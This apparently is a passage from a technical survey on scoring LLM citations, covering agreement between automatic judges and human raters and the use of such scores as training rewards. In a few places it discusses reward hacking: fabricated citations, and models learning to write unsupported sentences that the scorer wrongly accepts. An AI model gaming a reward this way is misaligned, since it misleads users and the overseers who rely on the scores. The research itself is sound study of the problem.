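For legal answers, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes five labels. One is for support that depends on an explicit legal inference, for example through a definition or an exception. Another is for sources that discuss the topic without addressing the claim, such as an agency's web page that describes appeals generally but doesn't give the user's deadline. A checker that relies on similar wording could easily mistake such a page for support.

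More detailed instructions do not guarantee consistent verdicts. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that different LLM judges disagree about whether a citation supports a claim.

#### Reading long sources

The study that produced the TRUE model found that every method it tested struggled with long inputs, and ALCE's passages were only 100 words long. The judge in *InsightRAG* receives the full text of the cited paper, with pages marked. It must identify the strongest passage and its page number, so a person can check the verdict without reading the whole paper.

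The clinical judge in *Verifiable by Construction* is given only the quotation, so its verdict is easy to check. But like GopherCite's raters, it cannot detect when the next paragraph changes the quotation's meaning. A judge given the whole paper can, though it may also credit evidence that an ordinary reader would never find.

All of these checks require a readable source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that FACT assumes each cited web address can be retrieved, and tests that assumption directly. *Cited but Not Verified* first checks whether the link works, then whether the page is relevant, and finally whether its content supports the claim. If *InsightRAG* cannot verify a reference, it marks the reference as unsupported without using the judge.

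## How closely do automatic scores agree with human raters?

Automatic scores usually rank systems much as human raters do, but they are far less reliable on single answers. This unreliability is often acceptable when a researcher only wants to know which of two systems cites better. It is a bigger problem for training, where the reward has to score one answer at a time.

### Ranking systems and scoring answers

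Bohnet and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement in 2022. In their task, Attributed QA, a system must give a short answer and one Wikipedia paragraph that supports it. They had each system's answers to 1,000 questions from Natural Questions rated by people. Five trained raters judged each answer by the AIS rules, and the majority judgment became its rating.

Bohnet and colleagues compared the share of each system's answers that raters passed with the share that AutoAIS passed. Across systems, the correlation was 0.96. Scores based on whether the answer matched a stored correct one had a correlation of only 0.45 with the raters' scores. The researchers concluded that AutoAIS was good enough to guide development.

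When they compared the verdicts question by question within each system, the correlation was much lower and varied more. They warned readers not to rely heavily on the AutoAIS score of an individual answer.

Both results can be true because opposite errors cancel out in a total. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 60 are supported. If AutoAIS wrongly rejects 10 of the supported answers and wrongly accepts 10 of the unsupported ones, it gives the system the correct score of 60% even though 20 of its 100 verdicts are wrong.

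Training uses the verdicts one by one. In best-of-n, one wrong acceptance can put an unsupported answer ahead of a supported one. In reinforcement learning, each wrong verdict pushes the model in the wrong direction. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, as noisy human labels do. But if the scorer makes the same mistake on every sentence of a certain kind, the model can learn to write more of those sentences.

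The 0.96 correlation is also partly due to how much the systems differed. Raters passed between 26.0% and 65.5% of each system's answers, and even a crude score could tell the best from the worst. Systems with similar ratings are harder to rank. For example, two of the systems used Google's PaLM language model to answer from memory and then searched for a paragraph to cite. Their AutoAIS scores differed by 6.6 points (48.5% and 41.9%), but their human ratings differed by only 0.8 points (49.4% and 48.6%), well within the margin of error.

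### Which way do the errors lean?

Gao and colleagues compared 450 human AIS labels with the automatic scores for RARR, the system that finds sources for existing text and edits the text to match, and found a correlation of 0.74. This correlation is across individual pieces of text, so it is more relevant to a reward than the 0.96. When AutoAIS and a rater disagreed, AutoAIS tended to pass a sentence that the rater had rejected.

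In some tests, AutoAIS scored attribution much higher than human raters did. For passages that PaLM wrote about Natural Questions, AutoAIS scored attribution at 45.6% before any editing, while raters scored it at 35.4%. When Google's LaMDA chatbot gathered the evidence for the same kind of passage, the scores were 39.5% and 18.3%, respectively.

Such a bias can change which system appears better. On answers from conversations, AutoAIS gave LaMDA's edited text 36.2% and RARR's 29.4%, while human raters scored RARR slightly higher, at 28.3% to LaMDA's 27.1%. The raters' gap is too small to mean much on 150 passages, but their scores don't show the seven-point lead that AutoAIS gave LaMDA.

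In Attributed QA, AutoAIS scored the weaker systems lower than human raters did, the opposite of its error in RARR. One system got 41.9% from AutoAIS and 48.6% from raters. Both projects used the same kind of NLI model, but the scoring rule may explain part of the difference. RARR keeps the highest of up to five probabilities for each sentence, so a mistake on any one snippet can be enough for the sentence to pass, whereas Attributed QA checks each answer against only one paragraph. After the pilot phase, only one rater labeled each RARR example, so some of the apparent errors there may also be the rater's.

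To test their citation scores, ALCE's developers paid people to judge answers from three systems on 100 questions from each of two datasets. ALCE's automatic judgments matched the raters' 85.1% of the time on whether the cited passages supported a statement, and 77.6% of the time on whether an individual citation deserved credit. The overall scores for each system were still close. On one dataset, ChatGPT's citation precision was 76.6% according to the raters and 74.4% according to ALCE.

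ALCE was weakest at flagging irrelevant citations. It caught 75.6% of the citations that raters found irrelevant, but raters agreed with only 66.1% of its flags. The main cause is that the NLI model has no output for partial support. If ALCE's precision were used as a training reward, about a third of its penalties for irrelevance would fall on citations that raters considered relevant.

### Agreement beyond chance

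A percentage of agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 citations are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with a perfect rater 90% of the time without reading a word. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

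Suppose a person and a judge each pass 80 of 100 citations and agree on 84. By chance they would both pass 64 (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement, $p_e$, is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.50. If each had passed 50 citations, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 84 matches would give a kappa of 0.68.

*Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026) tested an LLM judge on a task about the trustworthiness of news. The judge agreed with human assessors 86.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.50, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement. Kappa can understate agreement when one label dominates. AC1, which corrects for chance differently, was 0.85 on the same data.

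*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses an LLM judge to find citations to sources that don't exist. The judge matched a person's labels on 96% of 50 citations, but calling every citation real would have matched 88%, a difference of only four citations. On a larger set with 73 fabrications, the judge caught 78% of them.

For ALCE, kappa between the automatic scores and human raters was 0.698 for citation recall and 0.525 for citation precision. By a common convention, these count as "substantial" and "moderate" agreement, but a developer can't tell from those labels whether a score is good enough to train on.

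### The same scorer on different data

The best result in early 2023 came from GPT-4, which *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* found to be about 85% accurate on answers from Microsoft's New Bing. The paper cautions against too much optimism because New Bing also ran on GPT-4, so the same model wrote and graded the answers.

A year later, *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested many scorers on data from seven earlier projects. It reduced every label to "attributable" or "not attributable" and made half of the claims in each test set attributable. Its main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A label's F1 score combines how often a scorer is right when it assigns the label with how often it assigns the label when it should.

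The NLI model behind AutoAIS scored 85.2 on claims from Attributed QA. On ExpertQA, where specialists wrote questions about their own fields, it scored 54.5, little better than guessing. Testing the model only on Attributed QA would not have revealed this weakness.

Whether the model made more wrong rejections or wrong acceptances also depended on the dataset. On ExpertQA, wrong rejections made up 27.3% of all its verdicts and wrong acceptances 17.8%. On HAGRID, another of the seven datasets, wrong acceptances were about twice as common as wrong rejections (14.4% and 6.8%). GPT-4 erred strongly towards acceptance on ExpertQA. When prompted for a verdict without any reasoning, it accepted about two thirds of the unsupported claims.

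Li and colleagues tried to correct such biases by changing the prompt. Telling GPT-3.5 to be stricter and to check every detail mostly replaced one kind of error with the other, with little gain in the overall score. Showing it the question as well as the claim did not help either. The model sometimes rejected a supported claim because the claim did not answer the question, which conflates support with usefulness.

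Fine-tuning on about 13,000 labeled examples raised scores more, by an average of 9 points on the datasets that supplied the examples and 4.6 points on the others. But a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 still reached only about 80, which the researchers considered too low for practical use.

They also read more than 300 of GPT-3.5's mistakes. About two thirds came from missing a fine detail or failing to make a simple inference. In one case, the source described a man as a party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime", and GPT-3.5 labeled the claim that he had become a traitor as supported.

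### Human and LLM judgments at TREC

Thakur and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons on answers that 45 systems produced for TREC 2024. Trained assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which organises TREC, judged 6,742 sentences across 22 topics. They labelled each sentence as having full, partial or no support from its first cited passage, without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The assessors and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time. Given how often each side used each label, chance agreement would be about 34%, so kappa was only about 0.33.

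GPT-4o gave higher support ratings than the human assessors. It labeled 18% of cases as having no support, compared with 35% for the assessors. Under TREC's scoring, its labels averaged 0.64 points and theirs averaged 0.53.

A generous judge can still rank systems well if it is about equally generous to all of them. The researchers compared the assessors' ranking with GPT-4o's using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was above 0.79, so the two rankings agreed on the order of about nine pairs in ten.

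*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a related task, judging whether a document is relevant to a query. Across 22 queries, a group of LLMs ranked the systems much as NIST assessors did, though the two agreed less closely on individual queries.

### How good are the human labels?

All of these figures treat the human label as correct. Thakur and colleagues tested that assumption by having another person judge afresh 537 randomly chosen cases where GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed. For the topics that assessors had judged from scratch, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time.

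This does not show that GPT-4o is more accurate than the assessors overall, because the sample contains only disputed cases and one person settled them. The dispute was partly about the boundaries between full, partial and no support. Assessors chose "no support" for 47% of these cases, GPT-4o chose "partial support" for about half, and the new judge chose "full support" for half.

Some of the assessors' labels were plainly wrong. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives both ages, but the assessor marked "no support". Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. At other times they marked "full support" when the passage contained nothing relevant, perhaps because they already knew the fact. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as ignoring the end of a sentence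 or giving partial credit to a passage that only shared the sentence's theme.

LLM judges also tend to make the same mistakes. When the researchers gave the disputed from-scratch cases to Meta's Llama 3.1, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. Agreement between two LLMs is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

Human labels can shift when raters see the model's label first. On 14 other topics, NIST assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. They agreed with it 72% of the time, compared with 56% when assessors labeled from scratch. Kappa for the 14 topics works out at about 0.57. The two sets covered different topics, so this was not a controlled experiment, but GPT-4o's mix of labels was similar in both.

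The extra agreement came from fewer mild disagreements. Cases in which GPT-4o chose "full support" and the assessor chose "no support" did not become rarer (5.9% when assessors labeled from scratch and 6.3% when they saw GPT-4o's label). Assessors apparently still overruled labels they saw as clearly wrong but tended to accept borderline ones. Seeing the label may have helped some of them find text they would have missed, or they may have accepted it just to avoid deciding for themselves. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, but either way, labels made with the model's answer in view will make the model look more accurate than labels made from scratch.

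Raters and scorers may also see different evidence. Li and colleagues trace 26.8% of the errors they read to this difference, since the original annotators had often seen a whole web page while the scorer saw only an extract. One of their examples shows that auditing a label is hard too. An annotator had marked as attributable the claim that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The extract mentions a possible appearance in 2026 and says Ireland had not been in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". Li and colleagues considered the claim impossible to conclude from the extract. But 24 years before 2026 is 2002, and AIS allows a reader to do such arithmetic, so the annotator's label seems defensible.

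### Eight LLM judges in 2026

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested LLM judges as possible sources of training rewards. They generated a report on 25 topics, including beekeeping and black holes, and tampered with about 60% of its cited claims. One altered claim is that the Taylor series, a tool for approximating functions, is a finite sum, although the calculus textbook it cites defines the series as infinite.

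Eight judges each decided, for 624 claims and their citations, whether the cited page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the facts. The textbook is relevant but fails on support. According to the reference labels, 79.3% of the citations were relevant but only 18.4% supported their claims. F1 in the table is for the "pass" label.

| Judge | Relevance F1 | Relevance kappa | Support F1 | Support kappa |
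|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |

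The judges' F1 confidence intervals on support all overlap, so the test does not show which judge is best. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy.

Models with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. On support, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.671 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.649, but GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18.3% of the citations that did support their claims, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47.0%. These rates and the F1 scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of the unsupported citations and GPT-OSS-120B only about 2%. Used as a reward, GPT-5.4-mini would credit more unsupported citations, while GPT-OSS-120B would give no credit for nearly half of the supporting ones. Leung and colleagues fear that rejecting so many good citations could teach a model to hedge or to cite less.

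Leung and colleagues conclude that the main failure on support is rejecting good citations, but whether it is depends on the mix of citations as well as on the judge. Unsupported citations outnumbered supported ones by more than four to one in this test. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted 14% of the unsupported citations, or about 71, and wrongly rejected 21 supported ones. About 43% of the citations it accepted were therefore bad. If three quarters of a model's citations were good and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only about 5% of the accepted ones would be bad. The same judge's reward could therefore be fairly accurate for a model that already cites well but poor for one that is just learning.

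All eight judges were stricter than the reference labels on relevance, passing between 42.9% and 72.0% of citations. This was partly due to the instructions, which required judges to consider both whether the page discussed the claim's topic and whether it provided supporting information. A judge could therefore reasonably fail an on-topic page that contradicted the claim.

Six LLMs produced the initial reference labels. One human reviewer then confirmed the 870 decisions on which all six agreed and settled the other 378. The TREC results give two reasons to be cautious about these labels. LLMs share mistakes, and people who see a machine's label tend to keep it. Two of the eight judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, had helped produce the labels, and they ranked first on relevance and support respectively.

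Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap does not explain their findings, and say the cases the reviewer settled offer a fairer comparison. In those cases, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance. On support, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.750 to 0.672, while GPT-5.4-mini, which had no part in the labeling, rose to 0.780 and ranked first.

### Judges in law and medicine

Some studies in specialised fields report much closer agreement. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) compared an LLM judge with an expert auditor on citations in Chinese legal research reports. Both judged whether each source existed, whether the report represented it faithfully and whether it applied to the point at issue. Kappa was 0.82 for the labels and 0.87 for the scores computed from them. Agreement on scores was higher because some labels carry the same score, so confusing a "minor omission" with a "consistent" citation doesn't affect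 the score. The kappa for scores is the relevant one for a reward. But the comparison relies on one primary expert, so it doesn't show how often a second lawyer would have disagreed.

In medicine, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compared a judge with physicians on 1,285 exchanges between patients and an AI assistant at the Mayo Clinic. The judge and the physicians agreed 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852). *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* concluded that a panel of LLMs could reproduce physicians' checks of the facts in clinical summaries. Neither study was about citations. Medical knowledge can help a judge recognise a correct answer, but when the judge is checking whether a source supports a claim, that knowledge can lead it to pass a true claim that isn't in the source, as some TREC assessors seem to have done.

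Seo and colleagues tested citations and also measured how well people agreed with one another. Three annotators labeled 200 samples for each of five kinds of judgment. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that works for more than two raters), was at least 0.811. The automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, had a kappa of 0.788 to 0.879 with the majority label, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-4o, which scored only about 0.33 at TREC. The two tests used different citations and labels, but the gap suggests that a clearly defined question can matter more than a stronger judge.

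## How did the automatic score become a training reward?

Researchers first used automatic citation checks to filter training data, and from 2024 they used these checks to score a model's own answers during training. This kind of reward doesn't require people to compare answers, but people still supply much of what it depends on, including stored answers and the labels that trained the NLI models. Most of the reported gains are on automatic scores that resemble the reward.

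### Forum votes and a word-overlap filter

In *WebGLM*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to match WebGPT without paying experts for demonstrations and comparisons. Their 10-billion-parameter language model writes several answers from retrieved passages, and a separate scorer picks the best one.

The scorer works like WebGPT's reward model, but it is trained on comparisons based on thumbs-up votes on online question-and-answer forums. The researchers kept only questions with at least eight answers that each had more than three votes. They paired answers more than five places apart in the vote ranking, because scorers trained on closely ranked answers performed poorly. An early scorer rated longer answers above better ones, so they cut long answers to the median length for the question and dropped any shorter than half the median. This left 249,000 comparisons, more than eleven times as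 many as OpenAI collected for WebGPT.

The scorer could learn from the votes which answers forum users like, but not whether a citation supports a claim, because forum answers rarely have citations and the scorer's only inputs are the question and the answer. WebGLM's citation quality therefore had to come from the examples used to train the model to write answers.

To create those examples, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model wrote 83,000 cited answers to ELI5 questions. It often cited the wrong passage, or one that did not exist, even when the text was sound. The researchers therefore had a program compare each piece of text with every retrieved passage using ROUGE-1, which counts shared words regardless of order. The program replaced the model's citations with citations to the passages that matched well enough. It then discarded answers that overlapped little with any passage, cited too few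 passages or had too many wrong citations, which left 45,000.

Word overlap suits this task better than comparing whole answers with a reference, since a supported sentence often reuses its source's words. But a sentence that swaps two people's roles would still pass. Human evaluators rated citation accuracy on 210 sampled examples at 2.69 out of 3 with the filter and 2.37 without it.

This automatic check only selected examples for the model to imitate and never scored the model's own answers during training. The scorer scored the model's own answers only for best-of-n selection. The researchers left out reinforcement learning because of the computing power it required.

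Fifteen evaluators with master's-level education then judged the finished WebGLM system on 272 questions from OpenAI's WebGPT demonstration page. They rated its citation accuracy at 2.76 out of 3, compared with 2.84 for the largest WebGPT. In another test, evaluators ranked answers without citation marks, including one written by a human. WebGLM beat the human answer 43% of the time, compared with 45% for the largest WebGPT and 18% for the 13-billion-parameter WebGPT. These tests compared whole systems, so they don't show how much the forum votes contributed.

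### NLI checks as rewards

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, turned the measures in the ALCE benchmark into a reward. They started from Llama-2-7B, which cited sources for very few of its sentences even with examples in the prompt. To give it a basic competence, they fine-tuned it on cited answers from ChatGPT. They then rewarded three things:

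- **Correctness.** Each training question comes with a list of key facts that a full answer should contain. Each fact in the answer adds 0.2 to the reward, and each missing fact subtracts 0.2.
- **Citation recall.** Each sentence that its cited passages support adds 0.2, and each other sentence subtracts 0.2.
- **Citation precision.** Each citation that helps support its sentence adds 0.2, and each other citation subtracts 0.2.

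The TRUE model, the NLI model behind AutoAIS and ALCE, makes both citation judgments.

The three-sentence answer about George Harrison, used earlier to explain ALCE, shows how the reward is calculated. Its citations supported two of the three sentences, so it gets 0.2 for recall (0.4 − 0.2). Three of its five citations counted, so it gets 0.2 for precision (0.6 − 0.4). If two facts were listed and the answer contained both, it would also get 0.4 for correctness, for a total of 0.8.

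The researchers used the reward in two ways. One was rejection sampling, in which the model builds an answer one sentence at a time. At each step, it writes two possible next sentences for each of eight partial answers, then keeps the eight of the resulting sixteen with the highest reward. The best finished answer becomes an example for fine-tuning.

For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that trains a second model to predict how much reward is still to come. They attached each part of the reward to the text it concerned. In the Harrison answer, the sentence calling *Wonderwall Music* the first solo album by a Beatle had no support, so it would receive −0.2 at its end and another −0.2 at the closing bracket of its citation.

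The researchers also trained models with a single total reward for the whole answer, so the faulty sentence would share in the answer's 0.8. The detailed rewards gave better results on almost every measure. Rejection sampling generally helped more than reinforcement learning, and using one after the other worked best. The resulting model outscored ChatGPT, which had written its first training examples, by an average of 4.0% on ASQA, 0.9% on QAMPARI and 10.6% on ELI5, the three question sets in ALCE.

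Huang and colleagues measured these gains with ALCE's scores, so the NLI model that supplied the citation rewards also graded the result. If the trained model had learned to write unsupported sentences that the NLI model accepted, they would count as an improvement. The researchers also tested on ExpertQA, which was not in the training data, using AutoAIS and an automatic measure of factual accuracy. This tested the trained model on new questions, but it was not a strong check on the scorer, because the NLI model behind AutoAIS had done little better than guessing on ExpertQA claims in *AttributionBench*.

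### Comparing answers within a group

A model rewarded for supported answers also needs to learn what to do when its documents contain no answer. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, added a reward for refusing in such cases. Despite the phrase "Verifiable Rewards" in the title, only part of the reward comes from comparison with a stored answer, and an NLI model judges the citations.

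The first of two training stages used only 300 questions, all answerable from the documents provided. A statement that contained a stored answer earned 0.5. A correct citation added another 0.5, while an incorrect one subtracted 0.5, leaving the statement with a reward of zero. If a statement didn't contain a stored answer, its citation didn't affect the reward, even if the citation fully supported the statement.

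An answer could also earn up to 2 points for its format, which required the model to put its reasoning and its final answer between separate markers. An answer with the wrong format earned no points except partial credit for the markers it had used correctly.

The second stage used 3,000 questions, some answerable and some not. On an unanswerable question, the model earned up to 1 point for a reply that closely matched a standard refusal. On an answerable one, it earned 0.5 points for attempting an answer, on top of the rewards from the first stage.

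The researchers trained with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which most of the later systems in this section also use. Unlike PPO, it needs no second model to predict rewards, because it judges each answer against other answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. Sim and colleagues used eight.
2. The scorer gives each answer a reward.
3. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
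4. Training makes the answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. A limit on the size of each update, usually with a KL penalty, keeps the model from changing too fast.

For answer $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group.

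Suppose all eight answers have the right format and make one statement each. Two are correct and well cited, so they earn 3 points each, and the other six earn 2. The average is 2.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the two good answers an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If six of the eight had been good, each good answer would have had an advantage of only +0.58. A good answer therefore has a larger effect on training when good answers are rare.

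The 2 points for format make no difference here, because every answer gets them and the subtraction removes them. For the same reason, the model learns nothing from a question if all eight answers get the same reward.

This changes which of a scorer's errors matter. If a judge overscores all eight answers by the same amount, the error also cancels out and does no harm. But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify an isolated mistake. If all eight answers are good and the NLI model wrongly rejects a citation in one of them, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. Training then strongly discourages an answer that was as good as the rest.

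GRPO also applies one advantage to every token in an answer, so an unsupported sentence in a good answer becomes more probable along with the rest of the answer. This resembles the single-total reward that did worse in Huang and colleagues' PPO tests.

Sim and colleagues measured the results with Trust-Score, the average of three automatic scores for correct answers, appropriate refusals and good citations. They compared models that write out their reasoning before answering with versions that answer directly. Training raised Trust-Score by an average of 11.5 points for the reasoning models and 7.0 points for the others. Their citation scores rose by 11.3 and 16.4 points, respectively.

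Not every model benefited. The version of Qwen3-4B that answers without reasoning fell from 58.2 to 55.5 on ASQA. Llama-3.1-8B, also without reasoning, went from attempting only 1–4% of the questions before training to attempting all of them, including those it should have refused. Trust-Score could detect this because it scores refusals separately. But its three parts closely match the behaviors the reward encouraged, so a higher score mainly shows that the model learned those behaviors.

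### DR Tulu's citation reward

Stored answers are of little use for scoring a long research report because such a report can be good in many ways. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write these reports. The model, also called DR Tulu, first appeared in November 2025. Most of its reward comes from *rubrics*, lists of criteria written for each question. A language model drafts the criteria from search results and adds new ones during training by comparing the reports that DR Tulu writes. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each report against the criteria.

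The citation reward is separate. A program collects the text snippets that the searches returned, each with an identifier, and splits the report into claims with the snippets they cite. An LLM judge then gives each claim $c$ two scores:

- **Recall, $r(c)$.** If the claim has citations, the judge reads all the cited snippets together. Full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. If the claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. A claim that needs a citation scores 0, and one that doesn't scores 1.
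- **Precision, $p(c)$.** If the claim has citations, the score is 1 when the snippets are relevant to it and 0 when they aren't. A claim without citations scores 1.

The reward combines the two into an F1 score for each claim:

$$f(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c) + p(c)}$$

If both scores are 0, $f(c)$ is also 0. The average of $f(c)$ over all claims is $\overline{F_1}$. A second quantity, $R_{\text{fmt}}$, is the share of cited identifiers that belong to real snippets, or 0 if the report cites nothing. The final citation reward is

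$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

Suppose a short report on George Harrison's first solo album makes four claims:

| Claim | Cited snippet | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The album came out in November 1968. | Gives this date | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harrison recorded it in London and Bombay. | Mentions only Bombay | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| It was the first solo album by a Beatle. | Lists the album's tracks | 0 | 1 | 0 |
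| Harrison was the Beatles' lead guitarist. | None, and the judge says it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average F1 is 1.67/4, or 0.42. All three cited identifiers are real, so $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1. The reward is 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.65.

The need-for-citation test can greatly affect the reward. If the judge had treated Harrison's role in the band as common knowledge, the fourth claim would have scored 1 and the reward would have risen to 0.80.

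Valid identifiers contribute 0.40 of the 0.65 in this example, and a report would receive that 0.40 even if none of its snippets supported anything. The precision test is more lenient than ALCE's because the judge considers a claim's snippets together, so one relevant snippet can hide an irrelevant one.

### What the citation reward added

Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu with GRPO for 4,000 steps, each using 32 questions and eight reports per question. The citation reward was slow to compute because each cited claim needed two judgments. If every report had 20 cited claims, one step would need 10,240 judgments, which would take a person about 170 hours at one minute each.

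On ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision from 65.3 to 90.5 and its citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different LLM from the training judge, judged these results. This makes them better evidence than results from the training judge would be, although LLM judges tend to share mistakes.

The gains came from the whole training process, so Shao and colleagues tried to isolate the citation reward's contribution. They continued training the model from step 650 to step 1,300 in two versions, with and without the citation reward. The version without it did slightly better on average across four benchmarks (61.2 against 60.6) and on ScholarQA-CS2, which scores citations (86.7 against 86.4). They concluded that the rubrics drove the gains.

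The experiment provides little evidence about the first 650 steps, when both versions had the citation reward and may have gained most of its benefit. In the main run, the researchers turned the reward off at step 650 because it was no longer helping and it slowed training. They turned it back on at step 3,350 because citation quality had dropped, and kept it on until the end. The reward may therefore have helped the model learn to cite well early in training and restored citation quality later.

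They also tested whether training needed a powerful judge. The average score was 53.9 before reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, it was 59.6 when the GPT-4.1 models judged the reports and wrote the rubrics, and 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, did both. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on a stronger model's judgments.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also trains research agents and gives its two citation components the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Its instructions to the judge define "full support" loosely. The judge can give that label if "most information in the statement" is supported, and can give "partial support" even if a small portion contradicts the source. Under AIS, either an unsupported portion or a contradiction would make the whole statement fail.

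*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a citation reward to give a search agent more detailed feedback than a reward for the final answer, which can be 0 whether the agent failed to find the right documents or misread them. An LLM judge scores how much of the reasoning behind the answer is covered by the cited documents, and penalises irrelevant citations. Training standardises each score within the group before combining them, so that a score with a wider range doesn't dominate, and then gives coverage three times the basic weight.

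### Grounding without preference labels

The systems of 2024 and 2025 had already stopped asking people to compare answers. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) present the removal of human preference labels as one of the contributions of *EvidenceRL*. They argue that human feedback often rewards answers that sound plausible over answers that a reader can verify.

EvidenceRL checks whether the model's written reasoning agrees with the evidence it received, and doesn't score citation marks. It does this in two tasks, diagnosing heart conditions from hospital records and answering multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. For each section of a patient's record, an NLI model estimates the probability that the section entails the reasoning and the probability that it contradicts the reasoning. Subtracting the second from the first gives a result between −1 and 1. The grounding score is the result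 furthest from zero, so a strong contradiction in one section can outweigh weaker support in another.

If three sections score 0.3, 0.1 and −0.7, the grounding score is −0.7. AutoAIS would have ignored the contradiction behind the −0.7. EvidenceRL rescales the score to run from 0 to 1, which turns −0.7 into 0.15, and then doubles it, so the reasoning in this example would earn 0.3 of the 2 points available for grounding. EvidenceRL then adds as much as 1 point for correctness and 1 for valid format, and trains the model with GRPO.

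For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported by the record rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. Accuracy, measured by F1 on the model's top three diagnoses, rose from 37.0 to 54.5. A version trained without the grounding reward was slightly more accurate, at 57.5, but its average grounding score was 56.4, compared with 77.0 for the version trained with it.

Because the same NLI model supplied the reward and measured support, Tamo and colleagues repeated the measurement with another NLI model. The share of correct and supported diagnoses still rose for all five models they trained, but by 1.0 to 16.0 percentage points, compared with 5.3 to 29.8 with the first NLI model. They suggest that the gains looked smaller because the second NLI model had no medical training. Another possible reason is that the trained models had partly learned to score well with the first NLI model.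 The test can't separate these explanations, but it shows how much the measured gain can depend on the NLI model used for scoring.

An automatic score can also produce preference labels. For a comparison with EvidenceRL, the researchers had several models answer the same cases, marked the best-grounded response as preferred and the worst-grounded as rejected, and trained on those pairs. With Gemma-3-4B, 47.6% of diagnoses were both correct and supported, against 42.4% with EvidenceRL. Some of the gain may have come from weaker models imitating stronger ones.

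### Checking the answer for the sources' facts

RioRAG, the system introduced in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), takes facts from the sources and checks whether they appear in the answer. Most earlier attribution rewards check the answer's claims against a source, although SelfCite's reward comes from removing the cited text.

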